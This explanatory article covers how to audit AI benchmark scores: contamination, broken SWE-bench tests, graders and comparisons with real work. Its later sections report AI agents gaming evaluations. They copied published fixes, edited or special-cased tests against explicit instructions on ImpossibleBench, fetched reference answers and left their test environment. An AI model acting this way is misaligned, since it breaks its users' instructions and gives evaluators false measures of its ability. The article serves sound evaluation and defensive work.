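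The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI noted signs of memorisation on that test when it announced GPT-5.5. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 reported that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Neither announcement gives the number of points to subtract for memorisation. A second score without the flagged problems would help, although those problems may also be easier or harder than the rest.

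### How contamination fades during training

A model can train on a test question and have no advantage on it by the end of training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training text, left others out, and compared a model's accuracy on the two groups.

Larger models gained more from the same leaked questions. When each question appeared four times in 7 billion training tokens, a model with 124 million weights gained 5 points and one with 1.6 billion weights gained 20. Training on more text reduced the gain. With 12 copies of each question, the smaller model gained 18 points after a short training run but no measurable amount after one about seven times as long.

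To see whether the model was forgetting, the researchers inserted the questions early in a long run. Even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage once the model had trained on enough new text. The researchers then continued training a partly trained version of a larger model, OLMo-7B. Four copies of the test questions raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

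Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an early change that survives T further steps is about:

(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With typical values of γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to the training settings of two larger models, and estimated that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10% of its training data and OLMo-7B the first 40%. They did not test this by experiment because repeating such large runs would have cost too much.

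Forgetting depends on training with new text, and some of the advantage remained when the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread throughout training also had a stronger effect than questions placed only at the beginning or the end. Most importantly, when a leak occurs in the last stages, the model has little later training in which to forget it. A few test questions in early web text may therefore be harmless, while the same questions in the midtraining or reinforcement learning data could raise the score considerably.

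### Tests with written answers

Bordt and colleagues measured which of several answers a model rated as most likely. Many newer benchmarks require the model to write out a solution, which is harder to do from memory. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) by training small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems.

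When their training text included ten or fewer copies of the test, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply. For the largest model, with 344 million weights, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally contribute. Larger models memorise more easily, so they would probably need fewer copies.

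When the researchers then changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, scores fell to almost zero, even for heavily contaminated models. These models were too small to solve competition problems without having memorised them, so the result shows the effect of memorisation alone. A capable model that had seen the test would keep much of its score on altered questions.

A single copy did make the models better at predicting the text of the correct solutions, although the improvement didn't show up in the scores and the models still couldn't reproduce the solutions. In almost every case, the improvement took the model past the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for unlimited training on clean text. They estimated that limit by extending a curve fitted to small models, so it is a rough guide at best.

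Long solutions are hard to recite because one wrong token can keep the model from reproducing the rest. If a model reproduces each token correctly 99.5% of the time, it will recite a 100-token solution without error 61% of the time and a 400-token solution 13% of the time. Recitation is harder at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

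A tester could therefore run a benchmark at two temperatures and treat an unusually large drop in score as a warning. But this is unlikely to catch a reasoning model that has memorised only the final answer, because it can write any plausible working and then give the memorised number, which is only a few tokens long. Changing the numbers in the questions is a better test for this kind of memorisation.

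### When rankings survive

Inflation matters less to someone who only wants to know which model is better. If every score is 10 points too high, the ranking is still right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they tend to hold on new data while accuracy figures do not.

Hardt gives a more demanding example than the ImageNet twin. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web images. It was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

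But in both cases, the models were trained on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own data, so one model may be trained far more for a test than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has prepared better for an exam. His remedy, described earlier, is to give every model the same practice before testing. Without it, rankings can change on new questions, as they did on GSM1k, where some model families lost several points and others lost none. For example, if one model's score of 85% is inflated by 8 points and another's score of 82% is inflated by 1 point, the second model is better, by 81% to 77%.

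In rankings that combine many benchmarks, adding weak models can also change which strong model comes first. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three benchmarks, and a leaderboard ranks them by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They finish behind both A and B on the two benchmarks A won, but between B and A on the third. A's average place becomes 2.00 while B's remains 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model's scores have changed.

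Small gaps between models' scores are unreliable even on a single fresh test. GPT-5 led the 2025 MathArena results with 91.3%, but its true rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth, allowing for chance. A buyer can trust a ranking most when the gap is larger than the margin of error, the models had similar preparation, and they rank in the same order on a second test.

### Problems that were open until recently

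Leaked answers probably don't explain some of the strongest results. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on the August edition of ArXivMath, in which 25 questions, nearly half the total, came from papers that had just settled an open problem. Even if all its errors were on those 25 questions, it answered about 92% of them correctly. It could still have been trained on similar questions.

A model can also reach a correct final answer by guessing, so MathArena has another test, ArXivLean, that requires full proofs. Models have to prove results from new papers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For the September edition, a human reviewer kept only statements whose proofs could reasonably be written in Lean. On its 53 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%.

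These results show that the best models can do difficult mathematics that was new to experts only months earlier. But even a very capable model can gain a few points from questions it has seen, so the results don't measure how much any particular benchmark score is inflated. The problems are also precise and checkable, unlike much office work.

MathArena's team also tried a less precise task, giving four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to choose a topic and write a post for the platform's blog. Two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, wrote technically strong posts that a general audience could not have followed. Only Claude Opus wrote a very relevant post with new insights, and it still needed some editing.

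Four blog posts are too few to give a failure rate, and the mathematics tests give one only for well-defined problems. An insurer that handles 10,000 repair claims a month has to test the model on claims to learn how many it will get wrong.

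## Auditing the grading and the way answers were reached

A score can mislead even if none of the questions leaked into training. The grader may make mistakes, and a model that can search files or the internet may find the answer during the test instead of working it out.

Grading errors do more than lower scores. Suppose that a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If a model really solves a share q of the tasks, its score is:

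score = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

A model that solves 90% of the tasks scores 73%, and one that solves 70% scores 59%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. A perfect model scores only 80%, so readers may wrongly conclude that models have stopped improving.

### Narrow and wide tests

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

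The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

A narrow test can fail a correct solution, as in one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for the program's diagrams to show the type of each variable when the code states it. The programmer who made the original change wrote a helper function called get_annotation. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A model that adds the types correctly but gives its function another name fails, because the test file can't load.

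The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function nthroot_mod finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. A user reported that it sometimes missed the answer zero, and the task description covers only that fault. But the original pull request also fixed two other issues in the same function, and the tests check all three fixes. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

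OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models of early 2026 could honestly improve by only about three points.

### Why faulty tests reward exposure

A model that remembers the original fix can meet requirements the task never states. It can name a function get_annotation because Pylint's programmers did, while an equally good model that has never seen the fix has to guess the name. GPT-5.2 probably relied on memory in this way when it passed the Django task that needed an unstated parameter. That pass was one of the signs that led OpenAI to test what models remembered.

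Suppose that 82 of 500 tasks have such flaws. Model A was not trained on the fixes, solves 85% of the 418 sound tasks and fails all the flawed ones. Model B solves 80% of the sound tasks but has memorized enough of the fixes to pass half of the flawed ones.

| | Sound tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 0% | 71% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 75% |

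Model B leads by four points on the full benchmark but trails by five on the working tasks. Broken tasks also distort comparisons more as models improve. Once the best models solve nearly all the working tasks, most of the remaining difference between their scores comes from the broken ones.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built it from larger changes to 11 projects in several programming languages. After scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

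An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that had access to the code and could run the tests examined each task several times. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

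The audit found four kinds of defect. Two of them, narrow tests and wide tests, were already known from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now called these "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". A third was misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

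The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, makes scores too high because the tests leave part of the requested feature unchecked and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main defect for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Low-coverage tests are easy to miss because passing results don't draw complaints. Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so those tasks may also have low-coverage tests.

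OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it, and did not name a replacement. It explained that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and that these tests are often a poor general standard for judging other solutions.

### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI released a corrected benchmark in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table shows the main defect in each of these tasks.

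| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the task doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests miss part of the task | 1 | 33 |
| The task gives away part of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but they include 223 tasks in which the only specific change was to files that control the grading. The first three rows are closest to the defects OpenAI looked for. They come to 190 tasks, or 26%, which is roughly in line with OpenAI's estimate.

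When a task's instructions were faulty, the team corrected them and left the tests alone, because changing the tests would have changed what the benchmark measured. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then tried to solve the task from the new instructions alone. If that solution failed the hidden tests, the team kept the repair out of the benchmark. For example, one task involved listing the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". After the team stated the missing rule, all five systems it tried solved the task, which none had solved before.

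On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. Most of the best models' failures on the old version evidently came from flaws in the benchmark. However, the fixes were public before these models existed, so the models may remember some of them. The clearer instructions also make the tasks less like ordinary requests, which often leave things out. And the best models now score so close to 100% that the benchmark can hardly distinguish them, except perhaps on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

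Fixing faulty tasks doesn't always change a benchmark's ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but 19 agents stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Someone who used the faulty version to choose an agent would usually have chosen well but underestimated how much the agent could do.

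### Answers looked up during the test

Coding benchmarks built from old bugs are vulnerable because each bug already has a published fix. A project's files normally come with a complete history of changes, so if the benchmark's developers forget to remove the later changes, an agent can find the fix in the project folder. An agent with internet access can also find it on GitHub.

Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, call it solution contamination when a model finds the answer during the test. They point out that a programmer repairing a new fault can't look up how someone else will later repair it. A date cutoff doesn't prevent this, since the model doesn't need to have trained on the answer.

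Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor had a model read the full record of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and otherwise from the project's history.

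Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have been about 32% if Cursor had instead counted every retrieved fix as a failure, so the model could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues saw a similar result with a leading model that had passed 351 tasks by copying published solutions. It still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

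Access to the fixes also exaggerated progress. The table gives Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest listed effort setting.

| Model | With access | Access restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |

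From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by almost 15 points with internet access and by 6 without it. Composer 2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 with access but lower without it. Restricting the internet may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, so some of the decline may be unrelated to copying. Cursor promotes a private benchmark, which gives it a commercial interest in criticising public ones, but its own model had the study's largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

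The startup Datacurve had noticed the copying earlier, in a May 2026 audit. According to VentureBeat, the audit found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied the fix from the project's history in about 18% of its passes and Opus 4.6 did so in 25%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Yet Cursor found that Opus 4.6's score on the same benchmark fell by less than a point when it could no longer look up the fix. Either the model copied fixes it could have written itself, or the two companies' test conditions differed.

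VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found SWE-Bench Pro's grader rejected 24% of correct solutions, accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, and gave the wrong verdict about a third of the time. If the first two rates were right as stated, the overall error rate couldn't exceed 24%. They are more likely shares of all attempts, which would add up to about a third. The figures also warrant caution because they rely on a language model's judgements and Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark at the time.

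Other kinds of test have the same weakness. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by about 15% when researchers blocked one website that hosted the test data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment to cheat on a benchmark.

### The latest rates

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks for Scale AI. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not really do the task, and call the share of such passes the integrity gap. Some unearned passes involve no deliberate trick. In one, an agent stated that a painting was number 17 on a website's list, although the page it had opened showed no list, and the grader accepted the answer. The researchers counted a violation only if the record showed a specific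 shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it and an effect on the grade.

The table shows the share of passed tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro in which at least one attempt involved a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
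| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Violations rose steeply and then almost disappeared in the newest models. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better behaviour, because they used records from earlier test runs, and the models' access to the history and the internet varied between those runs. Rates were also much lower on other benchmarks, such as 3% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. How often a model takes shortcuts depends heavily on whether they are available.

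A model that stops copying can also lose points. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had copied on 12 of those. Judged by scores alone, the newer model would have looked worse.

Dan and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on their repaired benchmark while it could use the internet. In 5% of its 642 attempts, it contacted code-hosting websites, and in 25 attempts it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. They now block this access for every model.

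### ImpossibleBench

An evaluator who finds a suspicious pass often has to guess whether the agent broke the rules. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result so that, for example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input has to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that contradicts the first, so the same input must give both results.

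The models could see and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that followed these instructions would score 0%, so every pass means a model broke them.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained problems. Claude models usually edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detected a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

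These rates don't measure how much an ordinary benchmark score is inflated, since ordinary tasks can be solved honestly and SWE-bench normally hides its tests. In real projects, tests are often a better guide to what people want than an old description, so following them may not be deception. But the instructions here were explicit, and a user who tells an agent not to change the tests needs to know whether it will obey.

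The experiments also show what reduces the problem:

- With loose instructions, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but the strictest wording cut this to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it also lowered honest scores on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests without changing them kept honest scores up but stopped only some of the tricks.
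- An explicit way to give up and ask for a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

All these models date from 2025, and the rates for current ones may be very different.

### How well a judge model catches shortcuts

Reading thousands of records by hand is impractical, so most evaluators have a language model do it. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that such judges work very well in clear cases and that extra hidden tests add little. But on ImpossibleBench, where the correct verdict is certain, judges caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench tasks and only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

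In one case the judge missed, the task was to stop using some outdated settings in Django, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The model followed the test and said it was preserving compatibility with older programs, and the judge accepted this explanation.

An evaluator should therefore treat a judge's count of shortcuts as a minimum. If a judge catches half of the shortcuts, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of passes, then about 20% of passes actually used a shortcut. Luo and colleagues use a second judge to challenge the first one's verdict. Their system agreed with two human reviewers on all 31 attempts where the reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers disagreed on another eight, which were presumably harder to judge.

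The judge also needs a clear rule. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* sets one for Terminal-Bench based on what the agent obtained, not which websites it visited. An agent may install software and read documentation. It may even search for the solution, as long as it doesn't find it and then does the work itself. An attempt scores zero if the agent retrieves the solution or the expected output, even if it also did real work.

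### Closing the shortcuts

Evaluators can remove many shortcuts before the test starts. Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's history that came after the issue and allows no internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar steps and warns that stronger models may find other ways around them. Dan and colleagues also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the project, because some agents had changed files outside the patch in ways that fooled the old grader.

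Some teams attack their own graders first. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that models given only the task description could pass 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) without doing the work. In their method, one model looks for shortcuts, another repairs the grader, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass.

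A repair needs a new test. Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to read protected material, and replaying the agent's commands no longer worked. But another copy of the material was still in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts.

### A checklist for auditing a score

1. Write down what the model may use. If the real work allows internet searches, the test can too, but the answers must not be online. The authors of *SlackBench* (2026) caught agents fetching the reference answers from the benchmark's own storage, and decided not to publish all of them.

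2. Test the grader. The reference solution should pass and an empty answer should fail, but a grader with narrow or low-coverage tests can meet both conditions. Add a correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the reference, and a solution with one requirement deliberately left out.

3. Sample passes as well as failures. Suppose that a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and that a reviewer reads 50 passes and 50 failures. If 5 of the passes were unearned and 15 of the failures were correct solutions, the corrected score is (400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3) / 500 = 78%, close to the published 80%. A reviewer who read only the failures would have raised it to 86%, and one who read only the passes would have lowered it to 72%.

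4. Read the transcripts, which are the records of every command and response. Look for searches for the task by name, visits to the project's own website, edits to tests, and answers that appear without any work leading to them. If a judge model does the reading, check some of the attempts it cleared. Finding no shortcuts in 50 passes still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 6%.

5. Run the suspicious tasks again with the shortcut closed. Counting them all as failures punishes the model for looking things up, which may be what the evaluator wants, but it underestimates what the model can do.

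6. Rescore every model on the clean subset, meaning the tasks that have no known defects. Remove the faulty tasks from the passes and from the total, and use the same subset for all models. Don't compare one model's clean score with another's full score.

7. Report both scores. A large gap between them warns readers that other scores on that benchmark may have the same problem. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that a developer can do part of this itself. Its authors removed leaked history from the benchmarks they used, had a judge model check all their runs for shortcuts, and reported what they found.

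8. Publish the evidence. Ganhotra proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would state how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluators did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would include a second score for any cleaner subset, and companies would have to provide the same information for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI's audits fall short of this, because the company published its totals for SWE-Bench Pro but not which tasks it judged broken, so nobody else could rescore a model from them. Publishing verdicts on individual tasks needn't reveal the solutions, and a buyer can ask a vendor for them before relying on its score.

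## Comparing benchmark scores with results in real work

A benchmark score that passes every check for leaked questions, faulty tests and copied answers can still mislead a buyer, because work that satisfies a grader may not satisfy a client, an editor or a senior engineer. In several studies, such people have judged what AI models produce. The most useful of these studies used work that an automatic grader had already marked.

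### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026, METR published a study of patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. The AI-written patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

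A maintainer reviewed each patch and either accepted it or asked for changes. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate would be:

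0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50

The models' automated scores were on average 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, to 43 on pytest, a testing tool. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is wide, about 55% to 81%. An unadjusted rate of 34% could therefore correspond to an adjusted rate between 42% and 62%, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

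Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many patches were rejected because they didn't work properly, not because of poor style.

The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though Opus 4's automated score was clearly higher. On many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality.

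METR also converted its results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. These figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but when METR looked only at the best models of their time, the difference was much smaller and could easily have been chance.

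METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR also thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers were working with old issues and couldn't run the usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

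The models in that study are now more than a year old. Some newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's standard in their grading. One is FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, which grades patches on whether they are good enough for a real project to accept. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the models ran at different effort settings. Astra scored 96.9% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where a patch only has to pass tests. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the stricter standard may account for only part of that 54-point difference.

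### Trials with experienced developers

A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save time if it is easy to fix. To find out whether AI saves time overall, researchers have to time people working with and without it.

METR measured AI's effect on real work in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

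The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, which is why the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. An example shows how a model can succeed fairly often and still cost time. Suppose that a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and 20 on checking the result. If 40% of the results are usable and the others take 45 minutes to repair, the average is:

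5 + 20 + 0.6 × 45 = 52 minutes

If checking takes 30 minutes and repairs take 50, the average becomes 65 minutes and the model slows her down, even though its success rate is the same. Checking and repair were probably slow in METR's trial, because the developers knew their projects well and held them to high standards.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. In a February 2026 update, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. The trial probably understated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

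### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete freelance jobs well enough for a paying client to accept the work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the median project took 11.5 hours of professional work.

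Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's and rate it as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet or exceed it. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, uses the majority verdict of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement.

| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
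| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The best score has risen about sixteenfold in just over a year, so any dismissal of agents based on the original 2.5% is now badly out of date.

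High scores on other benchmarks were still a poor guide to these results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro even after Cursor blocked it from looking up the fixes, but it completed only 8.3% of the freelance projects. Most of those projects involve visual or audio work, so the comparison mainly shows that a coding score is of little use for predicting performance in other occupations.

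The agents' setup also improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that in the July tests each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore came from better harnesses, which a buyer would have to reproduce to get similar results.

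One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI models' attempts, but close up, the prongs that held the stone looked crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and unfinished.

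An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have been fooled, which helps to explain why the organisation still pays people to judge the work. The organisation also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%. On newer models, the automated judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A score from an automated judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two models but not to predict how much of their work a client will accept.

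Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the agents. A model can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance jobs an agent can complete.

### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial analysis. Experts from each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the original study, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Both tests used real professional work, but GDPval's tasks came with clear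 instructions and mostly called for documents, spreadsheets and slides.

Recent GDPval results are harder to find, and OpenAI published none for Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. A related test, GDPval-AA, ranks models by comparing their work head to head. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 still ranks above Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many freelance projects. This ranking also doesn't measure how much of either model's work is good enough for a buyer to use.

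The scoring rule can reverse the order of two models on the same tasks. Franzen reports that on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.2 met more of the written requirements but Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead in head-to-head comparisons. Neither rule is obviously right, since clients care about both whether their instructions were followed and the overall impression.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that improve on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice too. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could do a whole job.

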